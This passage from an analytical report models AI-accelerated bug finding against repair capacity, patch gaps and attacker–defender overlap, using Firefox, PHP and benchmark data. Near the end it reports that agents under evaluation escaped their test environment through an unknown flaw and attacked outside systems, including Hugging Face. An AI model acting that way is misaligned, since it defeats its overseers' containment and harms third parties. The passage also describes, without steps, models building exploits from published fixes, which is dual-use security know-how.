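The apparent drop from 423 to 63 means little, because one entry can cover many internally found bugs. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 such bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each one, which raises the count even if the number of bugs stays the same. They also write that Firefox has released new versions more often since September. Five versions came out in the ten weeks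 after Firefox 154, so each covers about two weeks instead of four.

If the 167 fixes in Firefox 159 took two weeks, the monthly rate was about 360, not far below April's. One release isn't enough to establish a rate, but there is no sign in it that the supply of vulnerabilities is nearly exhausted. Outside reports had not declined by August either. Firefox 153 and 154 each had more entries credited to outsiders than the 41 outside reports fixed in all the April releases.

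A second model found flaws that Mythos had missed or that developers had added since. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found 81 and suggested fixes for them. That is fewer than the 271 Mythos found, as one would expect if the easier bugs had already been fixed, but we can't use the drop to estimate how many remain without knowing the budget for each search.

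These figures also all count vulnerabilities fixed rather than vulnerabilities found. A release can contain fewer fixes because fewer vulnerabilities were found or because the engineers were busy, and it can contain more because the engineers were catching up on earlier reports.

### Reports that nobody fixes

Mozilla controlled both the search and the repair. Most people who find flaws in other people's software have to persuade the maintainers to act. *SoK* compares how often maintainers fixed the reports they received from different programs:

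| Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
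| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz is part of the maintainers' workflow. The next three programs sent small numbers of selected reports. Project Zero is a team of researchers at Google, Big Sleep is a Google AI agent, and FuzzingBrain is another AI system. The last five sent reports in bulk. Of these, syzbot is an automated service that fuzzes the Linux kernel, Patch the Planet is run by the security company Trail of Bits, and XBOW is an AI system that reported flaws through a bug bounty platform.

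Low fix rates for bulk reports predate AI scanning. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot both rely on fuzzing, yet maintainers fixed 71 percent of one program's reports in the first 90 days and 26 percent of the other's. *SoK* warns, however, that the programs differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the way a report arrives can't by itself explain the differences in fix rates.

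The share of reports that have been fixed can be very low just because most reports are recent. Suppose a program sends reports for six months, doubling the number each month, and maintainers fix every report exactly three months after it arrives. At the end of the sixth month, only 11 percent of the reports have been fixed. Anthropic's 5 percent might therefore rise considerably if many of its reports were new when it published the count on November 2.

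A low share of reports with fixes can also accompany a large number of fixes. Anthropic's two channels led to 629 fixes, compared with 82 for Big Sleep, but another 4,458 reports from Anthropic's channels have no fix. Some of those reports may be wrong or trivial, but any real flaws among them have been found and are still in users' software.

Large vendors that search their own code have fared better. *SoK* reports that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft each shipped many times more fixes than before. Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June, according to 何. Chrome also fixed outside reports faster when they credited an AI system, with medians of 16 to 26 days in 2026, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

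Microsoft's record is harder to interpret because it publishes neither its source code nor its list of unfixed bugs. In the DeepBinary tests, its updates over nine months stopped most of the serious crashes that the models had found in Windows but fewer than a third of the least serious ones. A company with more bugs than it can fix would also fix the serious ones first, though Microsoft may not have known about some of the bugs it left unfixed. According to 何, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that badly handled AI discoveries could cause more system failures and outages.

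A rushed fix can also leave the flaw in place. An earlier study cited in *SoK* found that about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. If the same share applied to the 271 Mythos bugs, about 19 would not be fully fixed.

### Adding repair to the growth model

The growth models in earlier sections treat a bug as gone once someone finds it. In Faghani's model, finding a bug moves it from a stock of hidden bugs, U, to a queue of known but unfixed ones, B. New code adds hidden bugs at rate η, and some hidden bugs disappear unnoticed at rate χ, as before.

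Write s for the share of hidden bugs that searchers would find each month at their original speed, and k for the factor by which AI speeds them up. They then find ksU bugs a month, so finds are proportional to the number still hidden, as in the Goel-Okumoto model. If θ is the share of finds that are real and worth fixing, the two stocks change at the rates

dU/dt = η − ksU − χ

dB/dt = θksU − min(B, μ).

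μ is the most bugs the team can fix in a month. When the queue is longer than that, the team fixes μ bugs a month. When it is shorter, the team fixes bugs at a rate of B a month, so each bug waits about a month.

The queue stays under control in the short run if bugs arrive more slowly than the team can fix them:

θksU < μ.

Dividing by θsU gives the largest speed-up the team can handle immediately, k = μ/(θsU). This limit is therefore low for a program with many hidden bugs, even if its developers easily kept up with the old search.

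In the long run, as noted earlier, finds settle at η − χ a month however fast the search is. The queue then receives θ(η − χ) bugs a month, and it remains stable if

θ(η − χ) < μ.

A team that can fix bugs faster than its developers create them will eventually catch up, however fast the search becomes, but otherwise it will fall further behind every month.

### A tenfold faster search

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden bugs and searchers find 2 percent of them, or 20, each month. Developers add 20 new bugs a month, so the number of hidden bugs stays constant. Every find is a real bug, and no bug disappears before it is found. The team can fix up to 30 bugs a month, so it keeps up easily, and the queue of bugs waiting to be fixed holds about 20.

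Now a new AI model makes the search ten times faster. The largest speed-up this team could absorb immediately is 30/20, or 1.5, so the queue begins to grow. Solving the equations for this case gives finds of 20 + 180e^(−0.2t) a month after t months, and the following totals:

| Months after the speed-up | Hidden bugs | Finds per month | Queue | Hidden and queued together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,020 |
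| 3 | 594 | 119 | 396 | 990 |
| 6 | 371 | 74 | 589 | 960 |
| 12 | 182 | 36 | 719 | 900 |
| 24 | 107 | 21 | 673 | 780 |
| 48 | 100 | 20 | 440 | 540 |
| 96 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

The queue peaks at about 726 bugs after 14 months, when discoveries have fallen to 30 a month, the most the team can fix. The queue then takes another six years to clear. Long before that, discoveries settle at 20 a month, the rate at which developers add new bugs.

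The total in the last column falls by only ten bugs a month because the team fixes 30 while developers add 20. While the queue lasts, searching even faster would move bugs from the hidden column to the queue sooner but would not reduce the total any faster. Doubling repair capacity to 60 bugs a month would make the total fall four times as fast, by 40 a month, and the queue would peak at about 424 and clear in less than two years.

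The example also shows how a curve of fixes can mislead forecasters. Discoveries fall by 90 percent in two years, but the team fixes a steady 30 bugs a month for more than seven years. Someone who saw only the fixes, or CVE records published with them, would draw a straight line and conclude that discovery was not slowing. The curve would flatten only when the team had cleared the backlog.

Firefox differs from the example because Mozilla moved more people onto repairs, which raised μ. Mozilla also planned to scan code changes as developers submitted them, which would stop some new bugs before they reached users and so reduce η. But the search also sped up more than once. Each new model can increase k again and find bugs that earlier models could not find, which in effect adds them to U. Successive models could keep the number of finds high for years, even if the yield from each one falls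 quickly.

A large queue can also make the team prioritize badly. Let L be the number of arriving bugs divided by the number the team can assess. When L is above one, Faghani multiplies the quality of the team's prioritizing by 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)), where the constant γ sets how much overload reduces that quality. With γ at 1, a team that receives twice as many reports as it can assess prioritizes half as well, and dangerous bugs wait behind minor ones. Faghani chose this formula for simplicity and has not fitted it to any team's record.

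All of the paper's results come from simulations of 260 connected systems with invented parameters, which Faghani presents as a check on how the model behaves, not as measurements. The abstract says that in networks built around a few hubs, limiting the connections between systems can reduce the spread of a break-in more than faster repair does, but the paper's own numbers conflict with this. In the simulation of such a network, with the search eight times faster, doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.657, while weakening the connections by 60 percent left it at 0.828. The stability condition follows from counting bugs in and out, not from that simulation, and a company could test it with its own records of tickets opened and closed.

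### The patch gap

In the model so far, a bug is harmless once the team has fixed it. But users are protected only when they install the fix, and once it is published, attackers can locate the bug by comparing the code before and after the change. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. Firefox has one before each release because Mozilla develops it in public, so fixes can appear in the source code before the update reaches users.

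Faghani describes the danger as a race. If attackers need δ days to build a reliable exploit (a working attack on the flaw) and AI makes them m times faster, users are exposed for

max(0, T − δ/m)

days, where T is the time until the repair is in place. For example, if an exploit takes 30 days and the repair takes 20, users are never exposed. If AI makes the attacker ten times faster, the exploit takes three days and users are exposed for 17. A repair time that was fast enough for years can thus become too slow without any change by the defender.

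Two studies in 2026 tested whether AI models can win this race. According to *SoK*, Anthropic reported in June that Mythos had used published fixes to build exploits for browser engines within hours. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported experiments at Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Starting from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, the model built working attacks against six recent Firefox releases. Users would only have had to load a web page for an attacker to read their files and steal their saved passwords. The model worked autonomously and used about $1,000 of computing.

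Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected partners, but anyone can download GLM 5.3, so limiting access to the strongest models would not have prevented the attacks that Ament and colleagues demonstrated. The low cost also matters because a large release contains many fixes, and an attacker needs only one that leads to a useful exploit.

The number of fixes that are visible but not yet installed grows with the rate of fixing. If users receive each fix an average of two weeks after it becomes visible, that number would be about ten at Firefox's 2025 rate and about 200 at the April 2026 rate. Most of the bugs involved would not be enough for an attack on their own, but a defender who fixes twenty times as many bugs would have to cut the delay to a twentieth to keep the number exposed at its old level.

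Mozilla's faster release cycle shortens the gap. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that Mozilla also keeps reports on fixed bugs private until most users have updated, although the changed code is visible. Vendors that keep their source code private reveal less before a release, but attackers can compare the old and new compiled programs once an update is out. The DeepBinary results show that models can find flaws in compiled programs.

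Installation is often the longest part of the delay. In companies, a software fix can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of employees' computers, according to research cited in *SoK*. In one study, half of the vulnerable machines still lacked the fix after 27 days with automatic updates and after 41 days with manual updates. If an exploit takes only hours to develop, even automatic updates leave most of those users exposed for a time.

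### What the public records show

If repair teams were overwhelmed, the time from report to fix should have grown. *SoK* measured this time in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors. The median for fixed cases was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 cases.

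Two features of this measure could hide a growing queue. The program gives vendors 120 days, so vendors may schedule repairs to meet the deadline whatever their workload, and postpone bugs that have no deadline. The median also leaves out unfixed cases, so it could look healthy for some time after a team had fallen far behind. In the worked example, if the team fixes bugs in the order they arrive, the bugs it fixes three months after the speed-up have waited less than three months, but a bug that arrives that day will wait 13 months.

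Attacks have not clearly become faster either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. For flaws that it listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the yearly median delay before listing has stayed between two and five days since 2022. Between 24 and 30 percent were listed by the day the record appeared, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, slightly later than the 1 to 2 days seen from 2020 to 2025.

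Figures from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, are very different. The first attack it observed came an average of 63 days after the fix in 2018 and 2019. By 2023 the delay was down to 5 days, and Mandiant's estimate for 2025 is −7 days, which means that attacks often began before a fix existed. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI discovery can't explain it. A few very early or very late attacks also affect an average more than a median, and Mandiant counts from the fix while the CISA comparison counts from the CVE record.

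*SoK* offers two possible explanations for the unchanged medians. Defenders may have absorbed more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't capture. It concludes that the records don't yet show which explanation is right.

The first reading fits Mozilla and Chrome, which had the staff to fix hundreds of bugs a month. It fits smaller projects less well, because thousands of reports sent to outside maintainers still have no fix, even allowing for recent or invalid ones. Investigators have confirmed that some attackers use AI agents, but no source attributes a measurable share of break-ins to them. If attackers were already finding and using the same flaws on a large scale, attack records would probably show it, so the second reading is at least part of the explanation.

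The attack records are also too old to test the most worrying result. *SoK* included only vulnerabilities published by mid-July, to allow time for attacks to appear. GLM 5.3 came out in August, so the unchanged median is not evidence of what attackers did once they could download a model able to turn Firefox's fixes into exploits.

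## Attackers and defenders searching the same code

Fixing a bug only hurts attackers who would otherwise have found and used it. How often a fix hurts attackers depends on how many bugs the program has, how much harder some are to find than others, and how similar the attackers' search methods are to the defender's.

### Anderson's million bugs

In a well-known pessimistic example from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with a day job can test for 1,000 hours a year, while a defender who works for the army, has the source code and gets help from allied governments can draw on 10 million hours.

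With a million such bugs, one turns up about every 1,000 hours. The attacker therefore finds about one bug a year, while the defender finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which is ten times too high for the hours it assumes.) The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is therefore 1 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take the defender 2.3 billion hours, or 230 years at the same pace.

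Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but the attacker could offset that with 100 helpers, who together would still do only a hundredth of the defender's testing. Second, a single change, such as a better compiler, might remove a large class of bugs at once. Third, designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to test completely, though Anderson doubted that vendors would accept the inconvenience to other developers.

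The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, as in the Goel-Okumoto model. Under that assumption, removing 1 percent of the bugs reduces the number of bugs an attacker can expect to find by 1 percent, no matter how weak the attacker is.

### When both sides find the easy bugs first

Anderson dropped this assumption in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*. In its model, testers find the easiest bugs first. After t hours of testing and fixing, further bugs turn up at a rate of about

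K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. This is also the slope of the Musa-Okumoto curve once t is large, with K equal to 1/θ. If K is 100, the next bug after the defender's 10 million hours takes about 100,000 hours to find. The part-time attacker would need a century instead of a year. But if K is 10,000, the attacker still finds about one bug a year, so unequal difficulty doesn't guarantee safety.

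The paper's main result is that making a program easier to search helps attackers and defenders equally in the long run. By the same reasoning, if an AI model makes everyone search ten times faster, the bugs left after t hours of testing with it are ten times harder to find, but the attacker also searches ten times faster, so the two effects cancel.

The attacker's and defender's speedups cancel only after the defender has searched the code again at the new speed. When the model comes out, all of the defender's testing has been at the old speed, so an attacker with the model finds bugs ten times as fast as before. To bring that rate back down to its old level, the defender has to search with the new model for 0.9t hours, where t is the number of hours already spent testing.

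### Two searchers and 130 bugs

Suppose a program has 130 bugs. In each trial, 10 of them each have a 1 in 100 chance of turning up, 30 have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and 90 have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A defender who runs 1,000 trials finds and fixes about 38 bugs, or 29 percent of the total.

An attacker then runs 100 trials using the same method and can expect to find 1.9 bugs, down from 10.1 without the defender's sweep. Removing 29 percent of the bugs cut the attacker's expected finds by 82 percent because the defender removed nearly all the bugs that were easy to find.

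The 82 percent is also the share of the attacker's finds that the defender found first. A sweep helps against an attacker only to the extent that their finds overlap, which depends on their methods. If the attacker uses an unrelated method, the bugs it finds easy are a random selection of the 130, and the sweep removes only 29 percent of what the attacker would find. The table also includes a middle case, in which half the bugs are equally hard for both methods and the other half have unrelated difficulties.

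| Attacker's trials | Expected finds with no sweep | After sweep, same method | After sweep, half related | After sweep, unrelated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 37.5 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 26.7 |
| 10,000 | 96.9 | 62.5 | 65.7 | 68.9 |

The sweep is most useful against an attacker who is weaker than the defender and searches the same way. The choice of method hardly matters against an attacker who puts in ten times the defender's effort, because that attacker mostly finds bugs that were too hard for the defender to find.

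Even the weakest attacker in the table has about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one bug after the sweep. To lower that to 10 percent, the defender would need about 21,000 trials if the attacker uses the same method, which is more than 200 times the attacker's effort, and about 42,000 if the attacker uses an unrelated method. If the attacker's method can find bugs that the defender's method never finds, as OSS Scanner did in radare2 after Daybreak, more trials with the defender's method will not find those bugs.

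The DeepBinary tests give one measure of overlap in real software. The AI models found roughly 128 Windows bugs, and Microsoft's later fixes blocked 58 of them. An attacker with the same models and budget would therefore have lost about 45 percent of those bugs, and a larger share of the serious ones.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarize their answer as being that further increases tend to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. When investment is low, each side finds only a few of many bugs, so the defender has probably missed the ones the attacker finds. But a fixed system has a finite number of bugs, and a defender who spends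 enough can find them all.

A simple version of the argument uses 20 equally difficult bugs and two independent searchers who spend the same amount. If each has a probability p of finding a given bug, the probability that only the attacker finds it is

p(1 − p).

This rises until p is one half and then falls. In the table, an effort of 1 is enough for each side to find half the bugs.

| Effort on each side | Share of bugs each side finds | Bugs only the attacker finds | Chance of at least one such bug |
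|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.14 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 1.2 | 72% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

The turn in the defender's favor depends on the shape of the discovery curve. If both sides use the same method, an attacker who searches after an equally diligent defender is in effect carrying out the second half of a search twice as long. With m(t) as the discovery curve, the expected number of bugs that only the attacker finds is therefore

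m(2t) − m(t),

the number that one more doubling of effort would add. On a Goel-Okumoto curve this rises and then falls, as in the table. On a Musa-Okumoto curve it rises to 0.69/θ and stays there. If finds grow as the square root of effort, it keeps rising.

So if the exponential cost that Böhme and Falk measured for fuzzers continued indefinitely, equal spending would never favor the defender. The advantage shifts to the defender only when each doubling of spending starts to yield fewer bugs than the last. This must happen eventually because a program has a finite number of bugs, but reaching that point could cost far more than anyone's budget.

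The result also assumes that the defender fixes each bug immediately and that nobody adds new ones. But some attacks need several bugs at once, which helps defenders. In the last row of the table, the chance that the attacker has two private bugs is only about 0.02 percent.

Repair speed matters too. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) models a queue of vulnerabilities, each of which attracts a growing number of attackers until the defender patches it. The average number of attacks per vulnerability stays finite only if the growth rate of attackers is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers each vulnerability and the amount by which the defender's patching capacity exceeds the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear.

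This condition can fail when AI speeds up both sides equally. Suppose each active attacker attracts 1.5 others a month and leaves at a rate of one a month, so the crowd grows at a rate of 0.5. A defender who discovers vulnerabilities at a rate of 0.9 a month is safe if patching keeps up. If AI doubles both the attraction rate and the defender's discovery rate, the crowd grows at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, but discovery reaches only 1.8, so the defender falls behind.

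The average becomes infinite because the model lets the number of attackers grow forever, which can't happen. The average stays finite in a second version, where attackers gradually lose interest. The more useful lesson is that a defender who speeds up only discovery or only patching can still lose to attackers who speed up by the same factor.

### How often people find the same bug

The overlap between real searchers is hard to measure because attackers don't publish their finds. *SoK* cites a 2017 estimate from the research institute RAND that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held vulnerabilities each year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimates a rate of 15 to 20 percent a year from bug records for software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. The estimates probably differ partly because vulnerabilities that stay private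 are harder to find than the average reported bug.

If the yearly chance of rediscovery stays constant, the gap between the estimates grows over time. Within ten years, other people would find 44 percent of secret flaws at RAND's rate and 80 to 89 percent at the higher rates. In the earlier example of Rescorla's cost argument, disclosure was worthwhile only if rediscovery was more than 80 percent likely. Even if attackers made every rediscovery, reaching 80 percent would take 27 years at RAND's rate, but only seven to ten years at the higher rates.

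Both estimates predate the use of AI to search for bugs. If AI gave everyone ten times as much search effort, and every bug was found ten times as fast as a result, the ten-year figures would become one-year figures. Keeping a flaw secret or leaving it unfixed would then be much riskier.

A sweep can be useful even when the rediscovery rate is low. In the example with 130 bugs, the weak attacker would find only 22 percent of the bugs that the defender fixed, yet fixing them removed 82 percent of the bugs that the attacker would otherwise have found. The defender had no way to tell in advance which bugs this attacker would never reach. Rediscovery studies measure something like the 22 percent, so they don't show the benefit of a sweep, which is the 82 percent.

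In October 2026, a case in PHP, a programming language that runs most websites, showed how quickly a flaw can be rediscovered. The case involved two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) lists three reports in 38 days. The security company Calif reported the first bug on August 11, another company, Wiz, followed on August 24, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on September 18.

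If rediscovery happens at RAND's rate, the chance that two more people will report a given flaw within 38 days is about one in 54,000. At 20 percent a year, it is about one in 3,800. But issuers published almost 90,000 vulnerability records in the first ten months of 2026, so even the lower rate would produce one or two such coincidences on average. The PHP case alone is therefore weak evidence that rediscovery has become common, though it is stronger evidence when combined with the Linux developers' accounts of duplicate reports.

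Similar tools probably contributed to the overlap. Calif was working in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program, and OpenAI was one of the other finders. After one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, a fourth group, at the software company Chainguard, found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model, according to the company's chief executive. Knowing that a particular program has a serious flaw can narrow the search enough to make the flaw easy to find.

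Finding a flaw early is of little use if nobody fixes it. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the history of one of the two flaws goes back to a 2024 security audit. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work repeatedly stalled. The AI-assisted reports made it a priority, and the fixes came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report.

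That is well within the 90 days that finders commonly allow, but this custom assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes were available. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone who had. Moussouris notes that each additional finder has to agree to keep quiet, which makes a leak more likely. High overlap therefore makes each fix more valuable but leaves less time to prepare it.

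PHP had several other flaws despite the high overlap on these two. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project fixed seven critical vulnerabilities in November, one of which came from an incomplete October fix.

### The defender's head start

Developers of the strongest AI models have tried to give defenders time to search first. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to selected partners. OpenAI gave open-source projects such as PHP access to cybersecurity models that it otherwise restricts, as Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports. The head start lasts until attackers have comparable models, and open-weight models provide a rough deadline because nobody can control who uses them. *SoK* collects several measures of how far they lag behind:

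| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| From Mythos reaching partners to the release of GLM 5.3 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 behind the leading US models, by a US government assessment | about 4 |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | about 8 (range 5.4 to 10.0) |
| Finding real flaws unaided, with most reports correct | about 10 |
| Finding real flaws unaided, with expert accuracy | about 14 |

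The last two measure the time from the first documented use of any AI system to the first documented use of an open-weight one. *SoK* treats them as upper limits because people may have used open-weight models this way earlier.

The lag may differ between building attacks and finding new bugs, which are different skills. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete attacks on browser engines in 12 percent of 410 attempts, close to Mythos's 14 percent. But in DeepBinary, GLM 5.3 found 13 bugs, while GPT-6 Sol found 116. Defenders with the best models may therefore have a lead of more than four months in finding bugs, though a new frontier model also finds more bugs for them to fix in that time.

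How much the head start helps depends on how fast the defender can repair bugs. In the earlier example of a tenfold faster search, the total of unfixed bugs started at 1,020 and fell by only ten a month because repair capacity was limited. A four-month head start would leave 980 bugs for an attacker with the same model to find or exploit, and an eight-month head start would leave 940. If the team could fix every bug as soon as it was found, about 504 would remain after four months and 282 after eight.

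These figures assume bugs of equal difficulty, so they understate what the defender gains by fixing the easiest ones first. *SoK* advises organizations with early access to start with their most exposed code, which would also make better use of limited repair time. It presents this advice as the reviewers' own inference, and nobody has tested it. Nobody has measured whether identity checks for access to restricted models reduce misuse, either.

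Restricted access also does not close the patch gap, so even when defenders find a flaw long before attackers do, they can have very little time to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

### Organizations that patch late

Even if a vendor fixes every bug in its current version, people running older versions are still exposed. Attackers don't need to search for new flaws in those versions, because the vendor's release notes describe the old ones. For example, a computer still running the curl version that preceded the April 2026 release had up to 57 publicly known vulnerabilities by mid-October.

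Murphy and Stone call organizations that spend little on security and update slowly "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. *SoK* cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

Many of these organizations have avoided attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will change this by making each attack cheaper. For example, if an attack on a small company has a 10 percent chance of earning $20,000, the expected return is $2,000. An attacker wouldn't spend $5,000 of an expert's time for that return but would spend $500 on computing, so the company becomes a target even though its software has no more flaws than before.

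Two campaigns from 2026 fit this prediction. The company Gambit Security, in a report that *SoK* cites, describes AI agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers at $25 a target. Cosandal and colleagues describe an attacker who used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut, a print management program. The agents targeted recently disclosed flaws, so the attacker didn't need any undiscovered bugs. The first break-in took less than four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Two campaigns can't show how common such attacks are.

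Unsupported software is at greater risk because it no longer gets updates. The October fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

A thorough search of the supported versions can increase the danger to these users. From each published fix, attackers can learn about a flaw that may also exist in the old versions, where it will remain unfixed. The users can replace the software or isolate it from other systems. Government guidance recommends isolation, but *SoK* found no measurement of how well it works.

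## Which discovery curves would signal dangerous capability

AI companies decide how widely to release a model partly based on how dangerous it would be if an attacker used it. Their published thresholds describe tasks that a dangerous model could perform. A discovery curve adds an estimate of how many more vulnerabilities the model would find for someone with a larger budget than the tester.

### What the laboratories count as dangerous

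Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two levels for cybersecurity. A model rates High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also rates Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

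The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations and another for enabling amateurs to carry out severe attacks. The criterion in the 2025 revision is instead whether a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but did not tie fixed safeguards to it. *SoK* includes the policy's third version, from February 2026, among the frameworks whose cyber thresholds determine what safeguards a model needs before release.

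None of these definitions specifies a number of bugs or a budget. OpenAI's High level comes closest to describing a curve, because scaling up an operation depends partly on cost. But a model could meet the wording of the Critical level whether it finds ten serious flaws for $1,000 or for $1 million.

The companies mostly assess these thresholds with their own tests. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, and rated it Critical. It had rated the model's predecessor High. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified flaws, compared with 32.1 percent for its predecessor.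 A model can therefore be rated Critical while failing more than half the tasks in such a test, so the score alone can't determine the rating.

Task thresholds have one advantage over curves because a single well-documented success can be enough to show dangerous capability. An incident in July 2026 showed that agents OpenAI was evaluating were dangerous, without the need for a fitted curve. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

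### What one test budget can hide

Failure in a test is harder to interpret than success, because the model may only have needed more time. Kim and colleagues list the budgets of the main cybersecurity benchmarks, some of which are:

| Benchmark | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a disclosed bug | 100 steps |
| ExploitBench | Exploit a known bug | 300 steps |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known bug | 2 hours |
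| SEC-bench Pro | Find bugs | 1.5 hours |
| MobileCybench | Find bugs | 2 hours |
| DeepBinary | Find bugs | 3 million output tokens |

A real search can be far larger. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines Anthropic's account of a Mythos campaign on OpenBSD. The campaign took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the best-known bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

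If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, and each finding came from a different run, between 2.4 and 4.8 percent of runs succeeded. A test of ten such runs would have had a 22 to 39 percent chance of finding anything. An evaluator could easily have recorded zero findings for a model that finds dozens of bugs in 1,000 runs at modest cost.

A test that finds bugs can also mislead if it is run at only one budget. Suppose a model finds five bugs for $5,000, and an attacker has $500,000. The attacker can expect 500 bugs if the number found grows in proportion to spending, 50 if it grows as the square root of spending, and about 12 if each doubling of spending adds one bug.

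Four patterns in discovery curves might reveal what such a test misses. None is among the laboratories' thresholds described above. Some of the measurements come from published work, but the reasons for treating the patterns as warnings come mostly from reasoning about the growth models.

### A yield that is still high when the budget ends

An evaluator can divide a campaign into equal parts and compare the number of distinct, confirmed bugs found in the last part with the number found in earlier parts. If the yield has not fallen, the total so far is a poor estimate of how many bugs the model can find, and an attacker with a larger budget may find many more at about the same cost per bug. Kim and colleagues published this measurement for GPT-6 Sol, which was still finding many Windows bugs when its tokens ran out. Using the measurement as a danger signal is an inference from the growth models.

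An easy target is the most likely cause of a false alarm. Even a Goel-Okumoto curve is nearly straight at first, because its slope has fallen by only a tenth when the searcher has found a tenth of the bugs. A mediocre model searching neglected code could therefore find minor bugs at a steady rate until the test ended. A steady rate is stronger evidence of dangerous capability when experts and fuzzers have already searched the code thoroughly, and when the later finds are as severe as the earlier ones.

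The evaluator also needs enough finds to tell a falling yield from a steady one. With 36 independent finds, a yield that halves midway through the campaign would give an average of 24 finds in the first half and 12 in the second, compared with 18 in each half for a steady yield. That difference is about two standard deviations, so with fewer finds an evaluator could easily mistake one pattern for the other. The evaluator needs more finds if bugs turn up in bursts, which is a reason to repeat the whole campaign.

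### Severe bugs in code that a strong model had already searched

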